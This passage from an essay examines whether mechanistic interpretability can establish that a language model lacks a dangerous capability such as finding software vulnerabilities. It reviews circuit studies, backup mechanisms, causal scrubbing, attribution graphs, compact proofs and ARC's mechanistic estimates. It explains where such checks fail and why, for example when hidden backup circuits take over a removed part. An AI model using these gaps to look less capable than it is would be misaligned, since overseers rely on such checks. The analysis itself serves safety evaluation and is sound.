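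A more ambitious reply is to prove a limit on what any mechanism of a given size could do, which avoids having to recognise the mechanism. Such proofs are older than the field. Barez and colleagues mention that Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert studied in 1969 which functions particular neural networks could and could not represent. The textbook example is a single artificial neuron that takes two inputs, each 0 or 1, and outputs 1 if w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ is greater than a threshold t. Suppose it has to output 1 when exactly one input is 1, and 0 otherwise. The four possible inputs give four conditions:

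0 ≤ t,  w₁ > t,  w₂ > t,  w₁ + w₂ ≤ t

Adding the two middle conditions gives w₁ + w₂ > 2t. Since t is not negative, 2t is at least t, so w₁ + w₂ > t, which contradicts the last condition. No choice of weights works, even one found by a method that nobody has thought of yet.

The limit disappears with a second layer of neurons. McGrath and Russin note that networks with many layers can in principle approximate any function, so a proof about a large model can't rely on its general design. The model's size doesn't rule out much either. A network with a hundred billion 16-bit weights can store at most 200 gigabytes, but existing programs that find software flaws are far smaller. A useful bound would have to come from the particular weights that training produced, and so far researchers have derived such bounds only for very small networks.

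### Harmless parts in combination

Some vulnerabilities can be found with ordinary skills, such as comparing two numbers. Suppose a program reads a message's stated length, reserves that much memory, and copies in the whole message. An attacker could send a message longer than its stated length and overwrite whatever comes next in memory. Anyone who compares the two lengths and knows how the program lays out its memory can see this. A code-completion model compares numbers when it writes loops, and it needs to know about memory layout to fix crashes, so an inspector who examined its features one at a time would have no reason to object to either.

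Full accounting faces the problem that a model may be unsafe even if each of its parts is safe. Checking the combinations quickly becomes impossible, because a million features form about 5 × 10^11 pairs and 1.7 × 10^17 groups of three. *Securing the Future of GenAI* adds that groups of neurons are often better units of analysis than single neurons, so an inspector has to decide which groups count as parts before checking how they combine.

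Defenders of full accounting can reply that a list of parts is not a mechanistic explanation. Franklin-Hall's *New Mechanistic Explanation and the Need for Explanatory Constraints* (2016) says that the leading philosophical accounts all define a mechanism as organised parts whose interactions bring about or constitute a phenomenon. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mechanisms in Science* (2015) likewise describes explaining what a whole can do by how its components are organised as well as by what they do. A full account of a network would therefore include its wiring, and the wiring limits which combinations can occur. If each of a million features strongly affected only a hundred others, there would be a hundred million connections to examine instead of half a trillion pairs. Whether large models are that sparse is an empirical question.

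Even with a complete description of a model's mechanism, someone would still have to recognise the capability in it. Ayonrinde and Jaburi observe that researchers already know essentially everything about a network at the lowest level, where it consists of matrix multiplications, but still do not understand the system. They compare this with physics, where it is not generally known whether the laws of thermodynamics follow from those of particles. Similarly, software vulnerabilities can go unnoticed for years in source code that anyone can read.

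### Capabilities that arrive in the prompt

The induction circuit can continue a repeated sequence that never occurred in training. An inventory of everything the network had learned by the end of training would not include that sequence, because the circuit copies it from the prompt. More general learning mechanisms make it even harder to show that a capability is absent. Suppose a company invents a programming language, and a user gives the code-completion model the language's manual and ten worked examples of security flaws. The model has no feature for the language, but it may find an eleventh flaw. A complete and correct explanation of the network could describe a mechanism that learns from examples without including anything that anyone would identify as finding flaws in that language.

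The definition of capability answers part of this objection, because reciting a flaw described in the prompt does not count. The amount of information a prompt can supply is also limited. A token from a vocabulary of 50,000 carries at most log₂ 50,000 ≈ 15.6 bits, so a thousand tokens carry at most about two kilobytes. That is too little for a large body of knowledge, but plenty to describe a method clearly.

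The fuller reply is to explain what the learning mechanism can and cannot learn. A mechanism that only copies will never learn to compare two lengths, however many examples it is given, and someone who understood the mechanism exactly could prove this. The argument from full accounting then still holds, but the explanation has to cover what the network could learn within the elicitation budget as well as what it has already learned.

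### Many steps and outside tools

A model with access to a computer could write a short script that sends random inputs to a program until it crashes, a technique called fuzzing. It could then read the crash report, adjust the script and try again. Each step is ordinary programming, and the system might find a serious vulnerability without the network detecting one in a single pass. Barez and colleagues point out that most methods for finding circuits explain how a model produces one particular token, and that it remains difficult to explain behaviour that unfolds over many tokens.

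Ayonrinde and Jaburi treat this as a limit on mechanistic interpretability. One of their criteria is that a mechanistic explanation should be about the network and not the surrounding system. They warn that a feature inside the model may only point to a process elsewhere in the system. Groups of AI agents may also have properties that an analysis of each agent would miss, as a flock of birds does. If the imagined chess engine used ordinary program code to search through possible moves and called the network only to evaluate positions, an explanation of the network would cover only part of how the engine plays.

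The same weights compute every step a system takes, and people can read the code of its tools. In principle, an account of a single step, together with that code, therefore determines what the whole system will do. Predicting that behavior is harder, because each step's output becomes the next step's input, and a small error in the account can grow. A developer might do better to claim only that the model adds little to what the same tools achieve without it. Fuzzing programs already find software flaws without a language model, so testers could measure how much the model adds.

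### Whether there is an explanation to find

Ayonrinde and Jaburi require an explanation to be about the model, to be falsifiable, to refer to things that really exist in the network, and to give an unbroken causal chain from input to output. An explanation can meet these requirements and still be incorrect. *Evaluating Explanations* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) discusses two studies of networks that had learned the same algorithmic task. Both studies gave apparently valid explanations of the same model, but their proposed mechanisms were inconsistent with each other. Barez and colleagues report that a third study later found both explanations incomplete and offered a broader one.

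Ayonrinde and Jaburi suggest using criteria from the philosophy of science to choose between rival explanations. One is that an explanation should be hard to vary, meaning that nobody can easily adjust it to fit contrary results. Claims that a model lacks a capability are prone to failing this criterion. For example, a developer might say that a model can't find vulnerabilities, then explain away each one it finds as memorised.

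Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, doubt that a network has one true set of parts. Biologists study organisms, organs and cells, and find real mechanisms at every level. If networks are similar, a component that seems to be missing at one level may show up at another, so anyone who claims that a component is absent should say which levels they searched. Williams and colleagues also argue that researchers can establish what a part does only by finding out what it contributes to the system's behaviour. To show experimentally that no part of a network helps to find vulnerabilities, researchers would therefore have to run the network on programs that contain vulnerabilities, and the result would depend on which programs they chose. A mathematical proof about the weights would not depend on that choice.

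There may also be no explanation that people could understand. Ayonrinde and Jaburi call a concept alien if it matters to a model's computation but nobody can translate it into human terms. Their principle of Explanatory Optimism is the conjecture that such concepts will not be a serious obstacle. The strong version is that people can understand everything important for the behaviour of a suitable class of intelligent systems, and the weak version is that they can understand most of it. They consider some version of the principle necessary for the field to succeed, but say they offer no arguments for its truth.

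The weak form may be enough for someone who wants to improve or steer a model, but it is not enough for full accounting. Suppose an explanation correctly predicts failure on a share c of the tasks that represent C, and makes no prediction about the rest. The model's success rate across all the tasks could then be anything up to 1 − c. If the explanation covers 90% of the tasks, the success rate could be as high as 10%. To show that the rate is no higher than 1%, the explanation must cover at least 99% of the tasks.

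AI Frontiers' *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* argues that the danger lies in this remainder. Much of a model's complexity exists to handle cases that no simple rule covers. An explanation short enough to understand will tend to leave these cases out, yet risks often arise in them. A defender of full accounting can answer that researchers don't need to understand the remainder if they can show that it is too small to change the result. For a dangerous capability, they would have to show this for every input the claim covers, because the remainder's effect could be small on average but large on the few inputs an attacker would choose.

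## How complete an explanation of a single task is

Before using an explanation of one task to argue that a model lacks a capability, people need to know how much the explanation leaves out. Researchers have checked this most thoroughly on a small grammatical task. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) explains how GPT-2 small, an early language model with twelve layers of twelve attention heads each, completes sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", where the right answer is "Mary".

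### From a task to a circuit

The work starts with a task and a set of prompts. Wang and colleagues generated theirs by filling fifteen sentence templates with random names, places and objects. They measured the logit difference, which is the model's score for the right name minus its score for the wrong one. Over 100,000 sentences it averaged 3.56, enough to make the right name about 35 times as likely as the wrong one, and the right name scored higher 99.3% of the time. They also wrote comparison sentences from the same templates with three different names, so no name was the right answer.

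The next step is to divide the network into parts. Wang and colleagues chose attention heads, and counted a head separately at each position in the sentence. Other studies use whole layers, single neurons or features. *Unboxing the Black Box* (Kowalska and Kwaśnicka, 2025) describes the network as a graph of nodes and connections, and a circuit as a smaller graph inside it. A part that researchers don't treat as a node can't appear in the circuit. Wang and colleagues left all the perceptron layers running, although the model could no longer do the task when they switched off all the perceptron layers after the first.

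The researchers used a method they call path patching to find the parts that matter. They ran the model on an ordinary sentence but replaced the activations along one route through the network with activations from a comparison sentence. If the logit difference fell, that route had been carrying information about the answer. Working backwards from the output, they found three heads that directly raised the score of the right name. Four earlier heads controlled where those three attended, and a further group supplied the four with information.

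Then they worked out what each group does. The last three heads attend to a name and copy it to the output, so Wang and colleagues called them name movers. To check this, they fed the heads a thousand names. In over 95% of cases, the name was among the five tokens that the head promoted most, compared with less than 20% for an average head. The four earlier heads steer the name movers away from the name that occurs twice, and the heads before them detect the repetition. Some of these are induction heads, the kind that continues repeated sequences, but in this task they instead signal where the repeated name first appeared. Knowing what a part does in one task therefore isn't enough to know what it does in another.

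### Three tests, and a backup that defeats one of them

The finished circuit had 26 heads. To validate it, Wang and colleagues knocked out every head outside the circuit, replacing its activation with its average over the comparison sentences. Let F(M) be the average logit difference of the whole network M, and F(C) that of the circuit C on its own. C \ K means the circuit with a further set of parts K knocked out. They set three criteria:

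- **Faithfulness:** |F(M) − F(C)| is small.
- **Completeness:** |F(C \ K) − F(M \ K)| is small for every set K of parts in C.
- **Minimality:** for every part v in C, there is a set K of other parts in C for which |F(C \ (K ∪ {v})) − F(C \ K)| is large.

A circuit is faithful if it performs like the full network. It is complete if the two still perform alike when the same parts are disabled in both, and minimal if every part of the circuit affects performance in some situation.

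An imaginary network with two parts shows why faithfulness isn't enough. Part A finds the right name and adds 4 to the logit difference. Part B does the same, but only when A is missing. Suppose researchers discover A and propose it as the whole circuit.

| Parts knocked out | Whole network | Circuit with A only | Circuit with A and B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| A | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| B | 4 | 4 | 4 |
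| A and B | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The circuit with only A is perfectly faithful because it scores 4, the same as the network. But knocking out A drops the circuit's score to 0 while the network still scores 4, so the circuit is incomplete. Adding B makes it complete. The larger circuit is also minimal, because removing either part lowers the score by 4 once the other is gone. Knocking out either part alone doesn't change the score, so a researcher who tested one part at a time would conclude that neither mattered, even though removing both drops the score to 0.

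If A and B found buffer overflows instead of names, the same results could lead to a safety failure. A developer could identify A, confirm that it accounts for the model's whole performance, remove it, and announce that the model could no longer find overflows, even though B would take over as soon as someone asked the model to find one.

GPT-2 small has such backups. When Wang and colleagues knocked out all the name movers at once, they expected the circuit to fail, but the logit difference dropped by only 5% because other heads started copying names to the output. The researchers added the eight most influential of these heads to the circuit as backup name movers. Four closely resembled the ordinary name movers, and the other four behaved in various different ways. Wang and colleagues suspect that the backups come from dropout, a training technique that switches off random parts of a network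 so that it learns to work without them. They didn't test this, but if they're right, a network trained without dropout might have fewer backups.

The full circuit recovered 87% of the network's logit difference but did less well on completeness. With 26 heads there are about 67 million possible sets K, too many to test them all. The gap between circuit and network was small for random sets and for sets made up of one whole class of heads. But when the researchers searched for bad cases by adding one head at a time to widen the gap, they found a set with a gap of 3.09, nearly as large as the original logit difference. Most of the sets this search found mixed heads from several classes and had no obvious interpretation.

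A cruder circuit shows the limits of faithfulness even more clearly, because it scored better on that measure than the full circuit while leaving out more of the mechanism. It lacked the backup heads and two heads that push against the right answer, but its gap from the network was 0.1, compared with 0.46 for the full circuit.

The minimality results were better, since every head in the full circuit made a difference of at least 1% in some test. *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* applied statistical tests to several published circuits and found that two did less well, because researchers could remove a fifth of their connections with little effect. However, an unnecessary part is a much smaller problem than a missing one when the claim is that a model lacks a capability.

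The circuit also led to a prediction about unfamiliar inputs. If the model finds the answer by discarding whichever name occurs twice, it should struggle when both names occur twice. Wang and colleagues inserted a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" in the middle of the prompt, and the model's error rate rose from 0.7% to 23%. When the extra sentence repeated the other name, the error rate was 0.4%. The researchers acknowledge that someone could have found these examples without the circuit, but their prediction of a weakness was correct.

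The explanation would have been a poor basis for claiming that the model lacked an ability, however. If the model followed the described method exactly, it would discard both names and have nothing to output, so it should do no better than guess. But it still preferred the right name about 77% of the time. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that they don't fully understand what happens on these prompts, where some heads attend to names in a pattern that never appeared in the original data.

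### Good on average, wrong on single prompts

A circuit's score also depends on how researchers calculate it. In *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) retested the same name circuit under slightly different conditions. The scores rose substantially when they cut connections between heads instead of replacing the heads' whole output. In the version of the test that best matched the original hypothesis, the median was well over 100%, meaning that the circuit favoured the right name more strongly than the full network did. The scores fell when they used activations from a random comparison sentence instead of an average, and fell again when the knockouts covered every position in the sentence. The score also depended on which of the two names came first.

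The variation between prompts matters more when the aim is to show that a capability is absent. Suppose the network's logit difference is 4 on each of two prompts, and the circuit's is 9 on the first and −1 on the second. The circuit averages 4, so it scores 100%, but it picks the wrong name on the second prompt. Miller and colleagues found this kind of cancellation in the real circuit. Scores for the middle half of the prompts covered a range of up to 50 percentage points, and a few outliers were in the tens of thousands of percent. Such extreme scores can arise when the network's own logit difference is close to zero, because the calculation divides by it. They conclude that the circuit matches the network's behaviour on average but not on many individual examples, and they recommend reporting the worst case too.

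If a circuit predicts a wrong answer where the network gives a right one, the circuit leaves out some ability of the network. An average can hide any number of these errors if other errors offset them.

Miller and colleagues also show that a network may not have a single correct circuit, even for a fixed set of prompts. They studied a tiny transformer that reports what share of the characters so far are x's. Its workings were already known because other researchers had compiled it from a short program instead of training it. One of its connections carries information about each character's position, which is the same for every input. Replacing that connection's activation with one from another input therefore changes nothing, and the connection seems irrelevant. But setting the activation to zero removes the position information, so by that test the connection belongs in the circuit.

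The choice of sentences to average over depends on what counts as part of the task. Averaging over sentences that all call for a name preserves the information that the answer is a name, so the resulting circuit doesn't include whatever determines that. Similarly, if every prompt in a study of vulnerability-finding, including the comparison prompts, asks the model to look for a flaw, the circuit will omit the part of the network that determines when to look for flaws. Researchers couldn't then use the circuit to find out whether the model looks for flaws unasked.

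### Causal scrubbing

*Causal Scrubbing* (2022) tests an explanation more strictly. It comes from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation where Wang and colleagues had also worked. The researchers first write the explanation as a small diagram of steps and say which part of the network carries out each one. If the explanation is right, certain swaps should make no difference, and the method makes as many of these swaps as possible at once.

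Suppose a network takes three numbers and has to determine whether either of the first two is greater than 3. The proposed explanation is that part A checks the first number, part B checks the second, part D combines the results, and nothing else matters. On the inputs (5, 6, 7) and (8, 0, 4), the first number is greater than 3 both times. If the explanation is right, researchers can replace A's activation on the first input with its activation on the second without changing the answer. They can also replace the activation of any part that supposedly doesn't matter with its activation on a random input. The more of its performance the network keeps after all these swaps, the better the explanation.

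Redwood's researchers tried this on the induction circuit in a two-layer model, using text where continuing a repetition was likely to help. The standard explanation recovered only 35% of the model's performance. A revised explanation, in which the heads compare three tokens in a row instead of one and receive information by several additional routes, recovered 86%. In a small network that checks whether brackets balance, two detailed claims recovered 88% and 84% when tested separately, but 72% when combined. Combining claims makes an explanation more specific, which allows more swaps and gives it more chances to fail.

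Passing the test shows that the information in an explanation is sufficient for the network's performance on the data, but not that each part is necessary. If an explanation lists every part of the network as important and gives each part's exact activation as its meaning, the test can only swap identical activations, so the explanation scores 100% without explaining anything. The argument from full accounting requires an explanation detailed enough for someone to check whether it includes a dangerous capability, and a perfect score doesn't guarantee any such detail.

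The developers responded by searching for explanations automatically under two extra rules. The first penalises an explanation for its size, measured by how many dimensions of the residual stream the model uses according to that explanation, so the trivial explanation scores badly. The second requires an explanation to withstand an adversary, which may add back parts marked as unimportant. If this noticeably changes the scrubbed network's predictions, the explanation has missed something. The developers accepted that these rules would not resolve every concern. The penalty favours small explanations but doesn't prove that any particular part is needed, and the adversary may fail to find what an explanation has missed.

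Other weaknesses come from the data. *Practical Pitfalls of Causal Scrubbing* tested the method on artificial examples with known answers and found that it can pass a wrong explanation when the swaps help on some inputs and hurt on others, leaving the average unchanged. Redwood Research notes that the method can't distinguish two features that always occur together in the data. Suppose every flawed program in a test set calls a certain copying function and no sound program does. A part that recognises the function's name would then pass as a detector of overflows. A developer could also mistake a real detector of overflows for a part that recognises the name, and would then overlook the capability.

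It is also unclear how high a score should be. One of the developers later wrote of figures like these, "I don't really know what those numbers mean." Buck Shlegeris, who also helped develop the method, said its main contribution was negative results, which helped persuade Redwood to stop working on interpretability. He doubted that anyone had produced a very faithful explanation of any model larger than a toy. One commenter in the discussion disagreed, worrying that the test set too high a standard for calling something a real circuit. That worry is reasonable when the goal is to learn something about a network, but a claim that a model lacks a capability needs a high standard, because the explanation may leave out that very capability.

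### Small networks that seemed understood

The strongest explanations concern tiny networks that do arithmetic. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, say that they fully worked out how a one-layer transformer does modular addition by adding angles on a circle. Their network worked modulo 113, like a clock with 113 hours. For a whole number k, called a frequency, let w = 2πk/113. The network represents a and b by the sines and cosines of wa and wb, and combines them with the school formula

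cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)·cos(wb) − sin(wa)·sin(wb)

and its counterpart for the sine. It then scores each possible answer c by cos(w(a + b − c)), which reaches its maximum of 1 when c is the correct sum. With k = 1, an answer that is off by one still scores 0.998, so a single frequency barely separates right from wrong. The network adds up the scores for several frequencies, and a wrong answer that does well on one usually does badly on another.

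Nanda and colleagues checked this account by ablation. Removing the frequencies the network supposedly used made its predictions much worse, while removing others did not. In the discussion of Redwood's causal scrubbing method, a stricter test, one researcher reported that the explanation held up quite well.

Their study includes a case in which examining a network's internals reveals a capability that tests miss. These networks first memorise their training examples and fail on new ones, then suddenly start to get the new ones right, which researchers call grokking. Nanda and colleagues found that the circular mechanism forms gradually, well before test scores jump. The memorised answers interfere with it at first, and scores improve sharply only as training removes them. Someone who tested the network just before the jump would conclude that it couldn't add, even though most of the mechanism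 was already in its weights.

The explanation became harder to defend when researchers extended it to related tasks. In *A Toy Model of Universality*, Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023) noted that Fourier transforms suit modular addition in particular, and looked for a more general account. They trained networks to combine the elements of a group, which is a set with a rule for combining any two members to get a member of the set. For example, the 120 ways of rearranging five objects form a group, and combining two rearrangements means doing one after the other. Mathematicians can represent each element g of a group by a matrix ρ(g), chosen so that ρ(a)ρ(b) = ρ(ab). For modular addition, these matrices are rotations of the circle. Chughtai and colleagues proposed that the networks learn such matrices, multiply ρ(a) by ρ(b), and choose the answer c whose matrix best matches the product.

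In 2024 Stander and colleagues studied networks trained on rearrangements and proposed a different mechanism, based on cosets. One kind of coset is the set of all rearrangements that send a given object to a given place. If one rearrangement moves an object from place 2 to place 4, and the next moves whatever is in place 4 to place 1, the combination moves that object from place 2 to place 1. The network can identify the answer from a few facts like this, without multiplying any matrices.

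The same evidence could fit both accounts. The simplest matrix for a rearrangement has a 1 in row 1, column 2 exactly when the rearrangement sends the object in place 2 to place 1. A neuron that tracks whether this happens is tracking both a matrix entry and membership of a coset. Finding such a neuron doesn't show which calculation the network performs with it.

Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, proposed a third account that combines elements of the other two. It centres on small sets of vectors. The matrices shuffle the vectors within each set, much as the rearrangements shuffle objects. They tested the account by using it to prove guarantees about the networks' performance.

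These are about the easiest networks to explain. Researchers know the mathematics of the task perfectly and can check the network's answer for all 14,400 pairs of rearrangements of five objects, but they still needed three attempts. If someone in 2023 had relied on the first explanation to claim that a network had no component for tracking where individual objects go, the claim would have been false according to the coset account, even though the explanation agreed with the network's outputs.

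The revisions to the explanation did not change anyone's view that the networks could combine rearrangements, and testing every input would have confirmed this without any explanation. Being wrong about the mechanism was therefore harmless here. Nobody can test every input to a large model, so a claim that it lacks a capability has to rely on the explanation for the untested inputs. Being wrong about the mechanism can then lead to being wrong about the capability.

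Networks also learn to multiply modulo 113, but earlier analyses found them using every frequency at once, which suggested a less interpretable method than the one for addition. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026), a workshop paper, attributes this to the choice of mathematical tool. Multiplying powers of a number means adding their exponents. Modulo 7, for instance, 2 is 3² and 6 is 3³, so their product is 3⁵, which is 5. Ordering the numbers by exponent instead of by size left only a few frequencies and showed that the network was again doing addition on a circle. Someone searching for that mechanism with the usual tool would have wrongly reported that it was absent.

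### Attribution graphs in large models

Wang and colleagues traced their circuit largely by hand, in a model far smaller than those now in use. In 2025 Anthropic published a method that automates much of this work and applied it to Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of its commercial models. For each prompt, the method produces an attribution graph, a diagram of how features in the model influence one another and the next token.

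To build one, the researchers first train a replacement for the perceptron layers. It is a relative of the sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites activity as a sum of a few features. If m is what a perceptron layer really contributes at some position in the text, and m̂ is what the replacement produces, then

m = m̂ + ε

where ε is the error term, whatever the replacement got wrong. The researchers add ε back at every layer and position, so that the output on this prompt matches the original model's exactly. They also keep the attention patterns that the original model computed. With those fixed, they can calculate directly how much each feature contributes to each later one. Finally they remove the features that hardly affect the output, group the rest by meaning, and test the result by changing features in the original model.

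One prompt asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas. The graph showed features for Texas becoming active on the way to "Austin", and when the researchers replaced them with features for California, the model answered "Sacramento". This is good evidence of an intermediate step that the output alone doesn't reveal. But the researchers said the method gave them satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Even in the successful cases, they thought they had captured only a small part of the mechanism.

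The error terms account for some of the remainder. Each is a list of numbers with no description, so a graph can show that an error term influenced the answer but not what it represented. Adding the error terms back also guarantees that the output matches the original model's, so the match is not evidence that the features explain much. In an 18-layer research model, the best replacement without error terms had the same most likely next token as the original model only about half the time.

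Because the attention patterns are fixed, the graph also shows what information moved between positions but not why a head attended to those positions. In GPT-2's name task, this would omit the main function of the heads that steer the name movers away from the repeated name. Later in 2025, Anthropic's researchers extended the method to also trace attention patterns back to features, which addresses this gap but not the error terms.

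A graph also includes only the features that are active on its prompt, so a graph of a coding model closing a bracket is no evidence about whether the model can find vulnerabilities. Researchers could draw graphs for prompts that ask it to find vulnerabilities, but they would have to run the model on those prompts first, and would then already know whether it succeeded. To draw conclusions about untested prompts, they would have to show that the same mechanism operates on those prompts and that no backup mechanism takes over when it fails.

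## Accounting for a whole network with proofs and estimates

A proof about a network's weights can cover inputs that nobody has run. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) showed how a mechanistic explanation can shorten such a proof. The researchers trained 151 small transformers to read four whole numbers from 0 to 63 and output the largest. Each had one layer, with one attention head and no multilayer perceptron, and on average they got 99.92% of inputs right. There are only 64⁴ possible inputs, about 17 million, so the researchers could also run them all and compare every proof with the models' actual performance.

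### An explanation that becomes a certificate

The networks all work in much the same way. The attention head attends more to larger numbers and copies whatever it attends to into the output. Raising a number by one multiplies the attention it gets by about 3.4, so the largest number usually dominates.

To turn this explanation into a guarantee, Gross and colleagues wrote a program C that takes a network's weights θ and returns a number. They then proved that, for every possible θ,

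C(θ) ≤ the true accuracy of the network with weights θ

The proof covers all possible weights, so it doesn't assume that the explanation is right. The explanation only helps the researchers decide which calculations C can skip. If the explanation is wrong, C returns a low number, which is a weak but true guarantee. A mistake in an ordinary circuit study can lead to a false conclusion.

The simplest version of C runs the network on every input. Another version needs less computation because it uses the fact that an attention head outputs a weighted average. For the input 7, 31, 50, 20, the program keeps the largest number (50) and the last number (20) fixed, then checks inputs made up of 50, 20 and 7, and inputs made up of 50, 20 and 31. If the network gets all of these right, neither 7 nor 31 can cause an error alone, and Gross and colleagues proved that the two can't cause one together either.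 The program then has to check combinations of three numbers instead of four.

Versions that need even less computation avoid going through combinations of three by assuming that the parts of the calculation they skip take the worst possible values for the network. This can be far too pessimistic. Suppose the network's margin over a wrong answer is the sum of two terms that both depend on a number y. When y is 1, the terms are −5 and +5, and when y is 2, they are +5 and −5. The sum is always 0, but a program that finds the lowest value of each term separately gets −10, because it uses y = 1 for one term and y = 2 for the other. Gross and colleagues reduced this pessimism by moving most of what depends on y into one term before looking for the lowest value.

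| Proof | Arithmetic operations | Accuracy guaranteed, on average |
|---|---|---|
| Run every input | 2⁴⁷ | 99.92% |
| Check combinations of three numbers | 2²⁵ | 95.3% |
| Check combinations of two numbers | 2²¹ | 70.2% |
| The same, without the correction for shared numbers | 2²¹ | 34.9% |

The second proof takes about four million times less computation than running every input, and its guarantee is less than five percentage points lower. Cutting the computation by another factor of sixteen lowers the guarantee by 25 more points. Gross and colleagues tried 102 versions of the program and found the same trade-off between computation and the strength of the guarantee throughout. Among proofs that used similar amounts of computation, the guarantees tended to be stronger for networks that fitted the explanation more closely.

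Gross and colleagues identify the buildup of small errors as the main obstacle to proving such guarantees for larger networks. Part of their explanation replaces a product of four matrices with a much simpler matrix, which is nearly accurate. But when they simplified the four matrices separately and assumed that the errors combined in the worst way, their limit on the total error was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, which made the guarantee worthless. Even in a plain sum, a hundred errors of 0.01 could add up to 1, although errors with random signs would typically add up to about 0.1. The researchers suspect that there is often no short explanation of why such errors cancel out.

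### From a lower bound to an upper bound

These proofs give a lower limit on how often a network succeeds, whereas showing that a model lacks a capability requires an upper limit. In principle, the same method can provide one, because it works for any score that can be defined exactly. The score could be 1 when the model fails at a dangerous task and 0 when it succeeds. Proving that the average score is at least 0.99 would then show that the model succeeds at most 1% of the time.

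Suppose someone wants to show that the number-picking networks can't pick out the smallest of the four numbers. The largest number is also the smallest only when all four are equal, which is true of one input in 262,144. Since the networks are guaranteed to output the largest number on at least 95.3% of inputs, on average, they output the smallest on at most 4.7%. Running the networks on every input lowers that limit to about 0.08%. If the threshold for having the capability is 1%, only the exhaustive check shows that the networks lack it.

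This shortcut works because a network can't output the largest and the smallest number at once. Dangerous capabilities rarely conflict with useful ones in this way. A model that completes code correctly may also find flaws in code when someone asks it to, so a guarantee about how well it does the first task doesn't limit how well it can do the second.

Without such a conflict, the unexplained parts of a network are a much bigger problem. Researchers can prove that a network can do something by finding one mechanism that works and showing that the rest of the network can't disrupt it. To prove that the network can't do it, they have to assume that everything they haven't explained helps as much as possible. Most of a large model is unexplained, so the upper limit they could prove on its success rate would probably be 100%.

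The choice of inputs also matters more. Gross and colleagues averaged over all inputs, each equally likely. For a language model, nearly all strings of random tokens are gibberish, so even a very capable model's average success rate at writing attacks would be close to zero. Even if someone proved that the average was at most 10⁻⁹⁰ over the 10⁹⁴ possible prompts of twenty tokens, the model could still succeed every time on ten thousand of them. A useful bound has to hold for the best prompt anyone could find within the elicitation budget, and for the model after any fine-tuning the budget allows.

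Finally, a proof needs an exact definition of success. A proof about attacking a program would have to cover what the target program does as well as what the model does. A proof about modelling human behaviour would need a formal description of how people behave, which nobody has.

### Estimates in place of proofs

Gross and colleagues suggest that researchers might avoid the build-up of errors by settling for guarantees about the typical case. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which helped fund their work, is pursuing a version of this idea. ARC's *Competing with sampling*, an account of its research in 2025, describes algorithms that produce mechanistic estimates. A mechanistic estimate is a number, such as a success rate, deduced from a network's structure instead of from sampled runs.

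ARC explains the difference with an example. Suppose a rough analysis suggests that a network's average output is 0, but the network outputs 1 on each of a hundred inputs that an algorithm checks. A sampling method would estimate the average at 1, assuming the hundred inputs are representative. A mechanistic method would estimate it at 100/2ⁿ, where 2ⁿ is the number of possible inputs, because it has found no structural reason for the other inputs to also produce 1.

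A mechanistic estimate therefore does not rely on the 3/n rule's assumption that untested attempts resemble tested ones. But it can wrongly suggest that a capability is absent, because a gap in the explanation can make an estimate false, while it only weakens a proof's guarantee. If the network in the example really outputs 1 on every input, the estimate is almost as wrong as it could be. Similarly, an algorithm that lacks an explanation of how a model finds vulnerabilities might estimate the model's success rate at close to zero.

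ARC therefore needs a standard for how good an estimate should be, and it uses sampling as the standard. If a network's output has variance V over random inputs, the average of N sampled runs has an expected squared error of V/N. ARC's *matching sampling principle* is the conjecture that a mechanistic method can always do as well:

squared error ≤ V/N, for about the computing cost of N runs

The method may use an explanation of the network that is not much longer than the list of the network's weights. To stop the explanation from just stating the answer, ARC requires the method to do well on average over many randomly chosen questions about the network. ARC has no formal definition of "mechanistic", so the principle isn't yet a precise mathematical statement.

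The intuition is that any surprising average must have a cause. Suppose a network outputs 0 or 1, and a simple analysis predicts an average of 0.5, but the true average is 0.49. Detecting the difference by sampling takes about 10,000 runs. If the difference arises because only the first ten bits of the input matter, an explanation can identify those bits, and the method can then get the exact average by checking all 1,024 combinations of them.

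ARC doesn't expect people to be able to read these explanations, which might be as long and obscure as the network itself. Not having to read them would be a considerable advantage for the argument from full accounting, because nobody would need to recognise a dangerous capability in a complete description of a model. People would define a task, and an algorithm would use the explanation to calculate the probability that the model succeeds at it.

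### Ten parameters and forty bits

In January 2026, ARC published *AlgZoo*, a collection of trained networks with between 8 and 1,408 parameters. The best-studied ones read a list of numbers and give the position of the second largest. The smallest of these reads only two numbers, x₀ and x₁, so it gives the position of the smaller one. It has two neurons and ten parameters, and is wrong on about one in 13,000 inputs.

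ARC built a version by hand, with every weight set to 1 or −1, that shows how the network works. After the network reads both numbers, one neuron holds x₁ − x₀ if that is positive and 0 otherwise, and the other does the same for x₀ − x₁. If x₀ is 3 and x₁ is 5, the neurons hold 2 and 0. The network then gives position 0 a score of 2 and position 1 a score of −2, so it correctly outputs position 0. It never makes a mistake.

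The trained network is slightly out of balance. Let Δ be its score for position 1 minus its score for position 0. The plane of possible inputs divides into six wedges that meet at the origin, and within each wedge

Δ = a₀x₀ − a₁x₁

where a₀ and a₁ are positive numbers that differ from wedge to wedge. The network should choose position 1 exactly when x₀ is larger than x₁, so Δ should change sign on the diagonal line where x₀ = x₁. In four of the wedges, one coefficient is larger in a way that guarantees the right answer throughout. The diagonal runs through the other two, where a₀ and a₁ are equal to within about one part in 2¹¹, or 2,048.

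That small difference gives the error rate. In those two wedges, Δ changes sign along a line whose slope is a₀/a₁ instead of 1. When the slope differs from 1 by 1/2,048, the angle between the two lines is half of that, because the slope of a line near the diagonal changes twice as fast as its angle. The two wedges together contain two such slivers, with a total angle of 1/2,048 of a radian. A full circle is 2π radians, and the inputs come from a distribution that is the same in every direction, so the share of inputs the network gets wrong is

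1 / (2π × 2,048) ≈ 1 / 13,000

This takes a handful of operations, and ARC puts the cost of getting equally close by sampling at tens of thousands of runs.
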